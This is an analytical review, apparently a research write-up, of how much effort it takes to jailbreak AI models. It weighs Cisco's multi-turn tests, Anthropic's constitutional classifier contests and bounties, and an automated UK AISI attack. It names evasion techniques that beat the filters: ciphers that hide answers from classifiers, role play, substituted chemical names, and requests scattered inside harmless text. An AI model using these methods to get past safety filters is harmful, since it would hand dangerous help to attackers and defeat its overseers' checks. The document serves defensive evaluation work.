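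The spread between models is wider than any gap between the two kinds of test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that multi-turn attacks work equally well on all models. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it. Infosecurity Magazine reported the reverse, but Cisco's own figures are clear. All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. Part of this may be because the two tests used different attacks and covered different subjects. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time on requests about murder and 4% on bomb threats, though each figure is based on fewer than 80 attacks.

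eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models* notes that Cisco's earlier study of open models had found multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-turn ones. Cisco has a commercial interest in such results. It sells security products, and Cisco (2026) promotes its own automated red-teaming framework. It also has ties to two of the developers it tested: Cisco's *Shields up* describes a collaboration with Anthropic and access to a restricted OpenAI model. Conley and Chang are candid about the limits of their work. They deliberately included prompts known to succeed often, didn't recheck the original labels of success and failure, and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would have.

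### Defenses tested one at a time

The record supports the claim that adaptive attackers break new defenses. Scale AI's red-teamers broke all four defenses they tested, succeeding on about half or more of the requests, and Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of theirs. Nasr and colleagues left out one promising type of defense, in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note, however, that such agents can do only a limited range of tasks. This defense also has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot deciding whether to answer a dangerous question.

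The claim has much weaker support for layered defenses. Li and colleagues added no separate classifiers and set no limit on queries. Nasr and colleagues tested defenses individually, although they say their attacks also worked against several guardrails combined. Their search attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a company could withhold. Attackers in both studies also faced no risk of losing an account.

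Account bans would hinder some of these attackers more than others. An automated attack that sends hundreds of failed prompts is easier to notice than a conversation in which a skilled person succeeds with five innocent-looking messages. An outsider who hides instructions in a web page may have no account to ban, so prompt-injection contests provide little evidence about how bans would affect jailbreakers.

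An output classifier could have mattered more to Scale AI's results. A jailbreak counted only if GPT-4o classified the answer as harmful, so every counted success produced an answer that an automated checker could catch. GPT-4o's task was easier than a real filter's, because it was given the harmful request the red-teamer was pursuing and didn't have to let millions of harmless conversations through. But the red-teamers never had to disguise an answer from such a filter, so their 13 to 17 minutes per success don't include the time that would have taken.

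## What did the first constitutional classifiers withstand?

Between August 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic tested constitutional classifiers, filters that can block a model's answers to attackers, in two contests with prize money and one automated test. Each test used a different version of the system and a different definition of success, so the results should be considered separately.

### From written rules to a filter

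A constitutional classifier's written rules are called its constitution. Anthropic's published constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. A much longer list describes what the classifier should treat as harmless, from the chemistry of baking to fireworks. The list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier's only task is to catch help with chemical weapons.

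A version of Claude without trained refusals writes requests in every category, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. In a step called augmentation, the developers translate, reword or disguise these examples, often making several changes at once. They also add harmless questions from outside contractors. For the first prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks, and they balanced these with harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

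Including the examples written from the harmless list in training improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This is probably because developers limit false refusals, and a classifier that can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a weapon recipe can stay within that limit only by blocking very little.

The developers fine-tuned language models to serve as the input and output classifiers. To counter the shared codes that Glukhov and colleagues described, the developers also trained the input classifier to block any prompt meant to set up a code or disguise the answer.

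The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

L = λ L_text + Σ L_class(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens, and L_class is a penalty that grows as p_t gets further from y. L_text, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next word badly, and it helps prevent the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. Because the sum covers every token, a low estimate for a harmful answer adds to the penalty at each token, so the classifier learns to flag harmful answers early.

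There is a complication, because a stopped answer stays stopped. What matters in use is the highest estimate so far, not the latest one. But training on the highest estimate alone is unstable, since only one token in each answer then contributes to the learning. The researchers combined the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_t is the classifier's raw estimate at token t. They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

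An output classifier can stop an answer after the user has already seen harmful text. The revised system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks in one test. The researchers then examined what a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped each answer. A language model classified 117 of these partial answers as harmful, which is 1.17% of all the attacks.

The prototype met Wei and colleagues' condition that a safeguard be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because the developers built its classifiers from that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was expensive, so they built the revised classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their experiments partly support Wei and colleagues, because larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false refusals.

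### Two months against the prototype

Anthropic announced the first contest in August 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied and the company invited 405 of them, most with some experience of jailbreaking. It counts 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants could use any technique to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They received a description of how the defense was built.

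Anthropic estimated the participants' hours from usage logs, calibrated against a survey of 69 of them. The best estimate is a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" cited in most accounts is the low end of that interval, but Anthropic warns that people may have exaggerated their hours in the survey.

To grade participants' answers, the researchers first had a version of Claude that did not refuse requests answer the same questions. A language model then listed the points those answers usually covered. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unrestricted Claude's answers. Unlike a real attacker, participants learned which of their answers had passed. For most of the contest, they could also revise a report once.

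Participants filed 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. None answered all ten questions well enough to pass, though nine did so for more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted answer, no single report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a syndicated article from MIT Technology Review, states that nobody got more than five answers, which is correct only for single reports judged by the stricter standard.

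Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the threshold. If answering most of the questions with half the detail were enough, nine reports would qualify.

Anthropic argues that these reports overstate the attackers' success. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. They reworded questions so vaguely that the answers were no longer about weapons, or obtained very long answers that mentioned enough of the points graders looked for. One answer to a question about a toxin scored 8 points out of 12 without naming the toxin. Someone with enough training could perhaps tell which parts of such an answer applied, but a novice probably couldn't.

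Some of the best-known universal jailbreaks were missing from the successful reports, although they still worked on models without classifiers. This may be the most important result for how much effort each use of a jailbreak takes. Before, someone could copy a published jailbreak with almost no effort. Against the prototype, the known ones no longer worked, and thousands of hours of searching did not produce a replacement.

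One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the participant had benefited from a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker on a real service could exploit a flaw in either the classifier or the surrounding software, and the company concluded that testers should attack the whole system.

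Anthropic paid out $95,000, about $20 per estimated hour of work. Almost $3,000 of that was for answering the survey. By Schechter's reasoning, the unclaimed $15,000 suggests that finding a universal jailbreak of the prototype cost at least that much. This inference is weak because participants earned money for partial results at half the detail and had little reason to go further. The contest also ended after two months, and a criminal could keep trying for longer.

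The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is a more serious limitation. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the contest, told the magazine that it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry. It refused too many harmless requests to be sold as a product. The contest showed that a filter could resist skilled people for two months, but resisting them is much easier for a filter with such a high rate of false refusals.

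### From partial answers to a failed project

Anthropic used the contest to estimate how far such a defense might set back a novice. Its model treats a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed. A detailed answer gives the novice a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. The company assumes that an attacker gets detailed answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, which matches the best participant's six questions out of ten. The average chance per step is then

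0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

A 50-step project would succeed with probability 0.95⁵⁰ (about 8%) without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰ (about two in a million) with them. Anthropic simulated this model and reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, which it presents only as an illustration.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failed step ends the project. If the novice instead notices each failure and tries the step again, he needs about 53 attempts to complete 50 steps with detailed answers throughout, and about 72 if the answers for 20 of the steps are half-detailed. The same loss of detail then increases his work by about a third, rather than reducing his chances 100,000-fold. Real projects fall somewhere between these cases, since some failures are obvious, others appear only at the end, and some use up materials that are hard to replace. The company acknowledges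 that novices could recover from some errors by asking more questions.

### What safety training contributed

For the second test, the developers rebuilt the system to make it usable. They expanded the list of harmless subjects, used more training data and more kinds of augmentation, reset the thresholds and switched to the smaller classifiers. They then attacked it with 10,000 machine-written prompts about chemical weapons. These combined published jailbreaks, attacks the company's own testers had found, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. Of the prompts, 5,681 used techniques the developers had kept out of the classifiers' training.

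The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so an attacker who picked from these prompts at random would need about 23 tries on average instead of just over one. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was also lower than in the contest. An answer only had to cover a quarter of the points in a typical unrestricted answer, and at least two of them. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions.

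The 86% figure reveals how little the model's own training contributed. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a version of Claude without refusals, so safety training alone stopped about one in seven of these attacks. A second experiment gave a similar result with prompts that people had written. The researchers took a random tenth of the prompts from the first contest and ran them against systems with different layers. The table gives the attack success rates in percent:

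| Protection | Prompts from the contest | Machine-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | about 100, by selection |
| Safety training | 14 | 86 |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2 | not reported |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because they come from different classifiers, questions and thresholds, but in both, the classifiers provided most of the protection. Safety training stopped about an eighth of the contest prompts that would otherwise have worked, and about a seventh of the machine-written ones. The classifiers then stopped about 95% of what was left in each case.

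This result supports Wei and colleagues' argument that safety training alone cannot prevent jailbreaks. The researchers had selected or designed the prompts to defeat Claude, so the result doesn't show that it answered most harmful requests in ordinary use. The model was also from 2024, and developers have strengthened trained refusals since.

Even a model without any refusals gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of the contest prompts (first row). Anthropic suggests that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. This loss of meaning is related to the jailbreak tax, but it occurs when participants disguise the question, before the model answers.

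The revised system cost far less to run than the prototype and refused far fewer requests. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points. That was 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also did better on all three measures than a version of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the researchers had only instructed to act as a filter.

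Chemists would have noticed the added refusals more than most users. On a sample of ordinary conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a benchmark written for experts, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. The low overall figure also comes from a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the new methods to cover the same range of weapons as the first contest, the system wrongly refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, still far below the prototype's 44%.

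The test's weakness is that it used a fixed set of attacks. Some were designed to get around classifiers, but nobody studied the revised system's responses and tried again. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the 4.4% figure wasn't enough to tell how long the revised system would last against attackers who adapt.

### Seven days in public

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced these results, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. It used classifiers for chemical weapons to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and visitors had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. Two days later, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

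Nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days. The Decoder (2025) reported that on 9 February Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one participant had succeeded, but that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demo closed the next day, four entrants had passed every level. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It considered another entrant's borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the entrant had to supply parts of the answer to the last one in the prompt. The other two had answers to all eight questions but no single strategy that met the contest's rules. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

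The company puts the total effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats by 339 participants. That averages about 11 hours and almost 900 chats per participant. The company's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count apparently excludes anyone who didn't.

These figures are an uncertain guide to how much effort a jailbreak takes. Dividing all the hours by the four successes gives 925 hours each, but people who failed spent most of those hours, and many of them probably repeated one another's attempts. The winning team may have needed only a small part of the total. The prize gives a firmer upper bound on the price of a universal jailbreak of this system, since somebody was willing to supply one for $20,000 and might have accepted less.

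Anthropic also didn't ask a similar crowd to attack Claude without classifiers under the same rules, so the hours spent in the contest don't show how much the classifiers increased the effort needed to jailbreak it. The automated test results suggest that the increase was large, as does the fact that old universal jailbreaks kept working on unprotected models.

Two features made jailbreaking the demo easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. On a real service, Anthropic would have had many chances to close the account of a participant who sent 900 messages, or to patch the weakness.

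The grader made mistakes, but they probably didn't affect the outcome much. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. According to Anthropic, a second run would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people submitted again. Anthropic also regraded the answers of two entrants who had passed seven questions and failed the eighth.

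Other rules made success harder to claim. Entrants had to pass all eight questions, and to win the larger prize they had to do so with one strategy. The number who beat the system depends on the threshold: six if seven questions are enough, four if all eight are required, and one if all eight require a universal jailbreak. A malicious user wouldn't care whether his method counted as universal, although needing a new method for each question would slow him down.

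The prototype lasted two months and the demo only six days, but the two contests took a similar number of hours, so the difference is smaller than the dates suggest. The demo probably fell sooner because it had fewer questions and a narrower subject, and because its participants got feedback at once. Those in the first contest had to file a report and usually had one chance to revise it. The prototype's extreme caution must also have helped it last. Anthropic hasn't separated these causes, and with only one universal jailbreak across the two contests, chance may explain part of the gap.

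The successful techniques included ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, role play, and innocuous substitutes for chemical names. On the day the demo opened, SecurityInfoWatch published a warning from Yuekang Li, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, that a capable model could get past the filter by communicating with its user in encrypted text. The developers had trained the input classifier to block such attempts, but it evidently missed some, as one would expect from Glukhov and colleagues' argument about shared codes. Still, a motivated crowd needed most of a week to find a code that passed both classifiers and produced detailed answers. Attackers later found further weaknesses, and Anthropic has since redesigned the system.

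### Should a partial jailbreak count?

On the day the first contest's results came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that novices need more than partial help. They need answers to the vast majority of their questions, and those answers must be specific enough to act on and reliable, since novices can't check them. Only a universal jailbreak provides all of this. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute makes a similar distinction in *State of Jailbreaks*, between a method that consistently produces accurate, harmful information and a chatbot that says something toxic once.

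The contest data partly support each side. If partial jailbreaks were easy to combine, participants should have done much better across all their reports than in any one of them. At full detail, the best result rose only from five questions in a single report to six across all of a participant's reports. But at half the detail, even the most resistant question had four successful reports, and the easiest had more than thirty. Nobody covered all ten questions alone, but a group that shared its partial jailbreaks could have done so. The large difference between questions also means that an attacker who needs only one answer may find it easy or very hard to get, depending on the question. The company recommends that future tests use the questions a real attacker would most need answered.

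Willison also asked DeepSeek's R1 model the demo's first question, about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent, and it answered without a jailbreak. This question was among the mildest, and knowing how to protect oneself from a nerve agent is very different from knowing how to make one. Still, the result shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid the effort of a jailbreak by using a less protected model.

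Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic, did not claim that the classifiers were unbreakable. He asked the magazine, "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" Requiring enough effort, he said, deters many people. By this standard, the universal jailbreak found in the demo helped measure how much effort the system required, even though it defeated the system. The standard also strengthens Willison's objection, since the effort needed for a partial jailbreak can be measured just as well, and a company that pays only for universal ones learns less about it. Anthropic did pay for partial results in the first contest but left them out of its headline claim. In its next contest, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic again asked for universal jailbreaks, this time offering up to $25,000.

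The distinction became a matter of national policy in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for all customers. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Anthropic said the government appeared to be acting on "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had been used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who disputed that the incident was a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, which she considers ordinary defensive work.

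If she is right, the episode is little evidence of how strong or weak the classifiers are. But it does show a limit of Anthropic's reasoning, which is based on weapons projects that need dozens of answers. A single software flaw can be enough for a cyberattack, so a narrow jailbreak may give a cyberattacker everything he needs.

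## Did later classifiers raise the cost further?

After the 2025 contests, Anthropic had a filter that was usable but expensive, and that participants had beaten within a week. In January 2026 Anthropic described its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which it had developed through several versions and paid red-teamers to attack at each stage. The final version costs far less to run than the first generation. It is less clear whether it is also harder to jailbreak, because the red-teamers found so few serious jailbreaks in any version.

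### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The first generation used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier never received the prompt. Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer harmless text so that the prompt classifier didn't detect it. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looks harmless without the prompt.

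These disguises also made the answers worse, which is a form of the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of questions right on a graduate-level science test, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Anthropic didn't rely on this loss for protection. The loss varied so much between attacks that someone could probably find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

The developers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, along with the conversation so far. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their strict proof about shared codes doesn't cover a filter that checks question and answer together. A code might still fool such a filter, but the attacker has to find one that the classifier can't understand even after seeing the instructions for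 using it.

Red-teamers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per query with the exchange classifier as with the older pair. However, the exchange classifier sees the prompt as well as the answer, and it is also built from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, than the old output classifier. Larger classifiers consistently caught more attacks in Anthropic's earlier experiments, so part of the improvement may come from the model's size rather than its access to the prompt. The larger model also made the system 50% more expensive to run.

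### A cheap screen for every exchange

The next version reduced the compute needed by using a cascade of two classifiers. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the main classifier, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the small classifier leads only to another check, so the developers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their collection. It also passed on about 10% of ordinary traffic.

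If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, screening every exchange uses about 0.33 units and rechecking a tenth of them uses another 0.10. The screen accounts for 77% of the 0.43-unit total, a share that matches Anthropic's own figure. Together with a newer main classifier and other engineering improvements, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. Because the screen used most of the remaining compute, any large further saving had to come from it.

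### Probes on the model's activations

A model computes thousands of internal values for each token it processes, and normally nothing uses them again once it has produced its answer. A linear probe multiplies each of these activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. At token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero means harm is as likely as not, and a positive score means it is more likely than not.

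The probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In Anthropic's example, which uses Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all the model's layers would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful. The developers made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm, and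 they gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE is a standard penalty that grows as the estimate gets further from y. The second sum runs over all tokens s, so the weights add up to 1, and τ controls how unequal they are. With τ at 1, the value Anthropic used, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening to a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. In Anthropic's tests, this worked better than gradually shifting the training toward the highest estimate so far, the method it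 had used for the first output classifier.

The developers tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they hadn't used in training. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small screening classifier and almost as few as the main one. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the main classifier, which the developers built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

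z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 3 (a 95% probability of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the final score is 0.3, or about 57%. The system blocks the answer if that score exceeds its threshold.

Anthropic also tested whether the probe and the main classifier tend to miss different attacks. The two overlapped less in which attempts they rated most dangerous than two separate classifiers did, and combining them let through fewer attacks than either did alone. But the test used a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the combined system would look for inputs that fool both.

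In a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The experiments by Bailey and colleagues support this for attackers limited to text, such as an outsider attacking a hosted Claude model, but not for attackers with white-box access.

### Twenty-one finds in 1.7 million queries

Red-teamers attacked each version through an ordinary programming interface. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in the first contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unrestricted one. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

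| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model it guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| High-risk finds | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Finds per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Hours to discover, as reported by the finders | 27 (average of four that passed all eight questions) | 100 (the one that passed all eight) | 33 (average of all five) | 30 (the only find) |
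| Computing cost (last generation = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Real traffic refused (%) | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.050 |

The rate of finds fell by almost three quarters from the last generation to the production system. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four finds, and the red-teamers made one. To judge how surprising that is, suppose that the two systems were equally easy to break. The production system received 198,000 of their combined 893,000 queries, a share s of 0.222, so each of the 14 finds had a 22.2% chance of falling on it. The probability that one or none did is

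(1 − s)¹⁴ + 14s(1 − s)¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

A difference at least this large would therefore arise by chance about 15% of the time.

Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the newer ones would have 8 or fewer of the 21 finds about 4.5% of the time. Counting equally unlikely results in the opposite direction raises this to about 7%. This is moderate evidence that the redesign as a whole made serious jailbreaks rarer per query. There is almost no evidence that the production system is stronger than the two versions just before it, because a result at least this favorable to it would occur about half the time if all three were equally strong.

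The same caution applies to Anthropic's main claim, that nobody in the program got passing answers to all eight questions from the production system. Four jailbreaks did so against the previous generation. If the two systems were equally weak, there would still be a 0.778⁴, or about 37%, chance that all four successes came against the older one.

These calculations also treat every query as an independent attempt. Red-teamers send thousands of related queries, and one talented person may account for several finds, so the percentages understate the true uncertainty.

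Discovery times did not rise steadily. The only discovery on the production system took 30 hours, and Anthropic points out that the fastest discovery on every other version was quicker. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally strong. The times also leave out everyone who failed. Anthropic estimates that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the production system in total, almost sixty times the 30 hours reported by the one who succeeded.

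### What else changed between the tests

The guarded model differed, as the table shows. Anthropic thinks this mattered little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, as its earlier experiments also suggested. A more capable model might still help an attacker because it can understand requests that are disguised more elaborately, as Wei and colleagues warned.

For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones to practice on, along with the grading criteria, which should have made the attackers more effective. The company raised the largest reward to $35,000 and added a bonus for especially detailed answers, but it paid less for jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions. Someone who had passed six questions then had less reason to report it, and fewer such reports would lower the count of high-risk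 finds even if the defense were no better.

Red-teamers previously paid for queries with credits, but the later program did not require credits. Free queries encourage people to try many slight variations, which lowers the number of jailbreaks found per thousand queries without making them any harder to find. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by having one group attack the old and new systems in the same weeks, with the same questions and rewards.

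According to a footnote in the company's paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, with "substantial effort and automated tools". The table leaves these out. The bounty results therefore indicate only what the program's participants could do, and more skilled attackers with better tools could do more.

The savings in compute are much clearer than any gain in robustness. The production probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so on the same scale as before, the system uses about 0.055 units of compute per exchange instead of 0.43. This is the eightfold saving Anthropic reports over the two-stage version. Compared with the last generation, compute fell by more than 96%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, while the classifiers it tested in 2025 added 23.7%. Zou and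 colleagues observed in 2023 that few people use the best defenses for image classifiers, partly because they need so much computation, an objection that hardly applies to this system.

Refusals fell less than Anthropic implies in its summary. In December 2025 the company ran the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from 0.38%, but the older figure comes from a small sample and a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the previous generation in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate versions refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

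### An automated attack for $330

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports a fully automated black-box attack that produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. With some basic further prompting, answers to biology questions not used in the search earned an average of 68% of the available points. A similar attack on the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 took about $210 and 800,000 queries.

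The $330, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's largest bounty, covers only the queries. UK AISI says the method took months of research and development. If that meant three months' work by one specialist at $15,000 a month, the first jailbreak would have cost about $45,000, more than the bounty. Anyone else would have to repeat much of that work, because AISI withheld some details and released neither its code nor the working jailbreaks. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

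The research is a fixed cost, however. If the same method still works after a patch, the attacker can run the search again and find another jailbreak for only a few hundred dollars. Blaze warned that a new tool can shorten the time a safe resists attack, and automation has the same effect here. The method's inventors pay most of the discovery cost, and anyone who gets a finished jailbreak from them needs neither their skill nor their budget.

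The $330 also leaves out the accounts an ordinary attacker would lose. The Institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Suppose that the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 blocks. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, which at $5 each would cost $16,500, fifty times the price of the queries. These numbers are only illustrative, but enforcement could add far more to the attacker's bill than computing does. An attacker whose search worked with far fewer blocked queries would avoid much of that expense.

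The attack targeted only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had already found. They describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop. This further supports Wei and colleagues' view that safety training alone is a weak barrier against a skilled attacker. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks of this kind and found that they did not make the model's answers much worse.

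The Institute probably defeated an earlier version of the classifiers than the production system. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report attacking the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the production system on that model's traffic four days later, and the trial didn't block anything. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim about the production system. But Davies and colleagues argue that the attack exploits basic properties of machine-learned classifiers, and that better classifiers alone may not stop it. They recommend also monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

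Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks that takes such differences in effort into account. It scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique separately from how much effort the technique takes to use. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover gets the lowest score for ease of discovery, however easy it is to use. The two scores roughly correspond to the effort of discovering a jailbreak and the effort of each use. The first score can change suddenly, since one publication can make a difficult technique available to everyone.

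### Wider margins and new checks

Both companies developed measures against the automated attack after the Institute shared its results, but neither has published how much it would cost to defeat them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic introduced its redesigned filters in early 2026. It then made them stricter for Claude Fable 5, released in June, because that model has the same hacking ability as a version the company offers only to selected partners.

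Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers for cyberattacks deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who slips slightly past the classifier may then reach only harmless material, and needs a stronger jailbreak to get anything dangerous. The drawback is more false alarms. A writer for Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filters, though it worked normally a short time later.

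A false alarm on Fable 5 does less harm than an outright refusal, because the system passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. But some of the model's resistance comes from stricter thresholds rather than from better detection, so it is hard to compare with the classifiers in the table. The 2024 prototype also resisted attackers well but refused a large share of ordinary requests.

Anthropic has since made its safeguards stricter in one area and looser in another. After Amazon researchers reported the bypass that led to the government's order in June, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In biology, Anthropic retrained its classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch, and says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on dangerous ones.

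Anthropic considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 minor because, in its view, none reached the most harmful behavior the classifiers are meant to block. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that two governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing before release and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or expensive. In July 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* tested 1,000 random combinations of widely available techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts on the model. None was universal, which the leaderboard defined as succeeding on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects.

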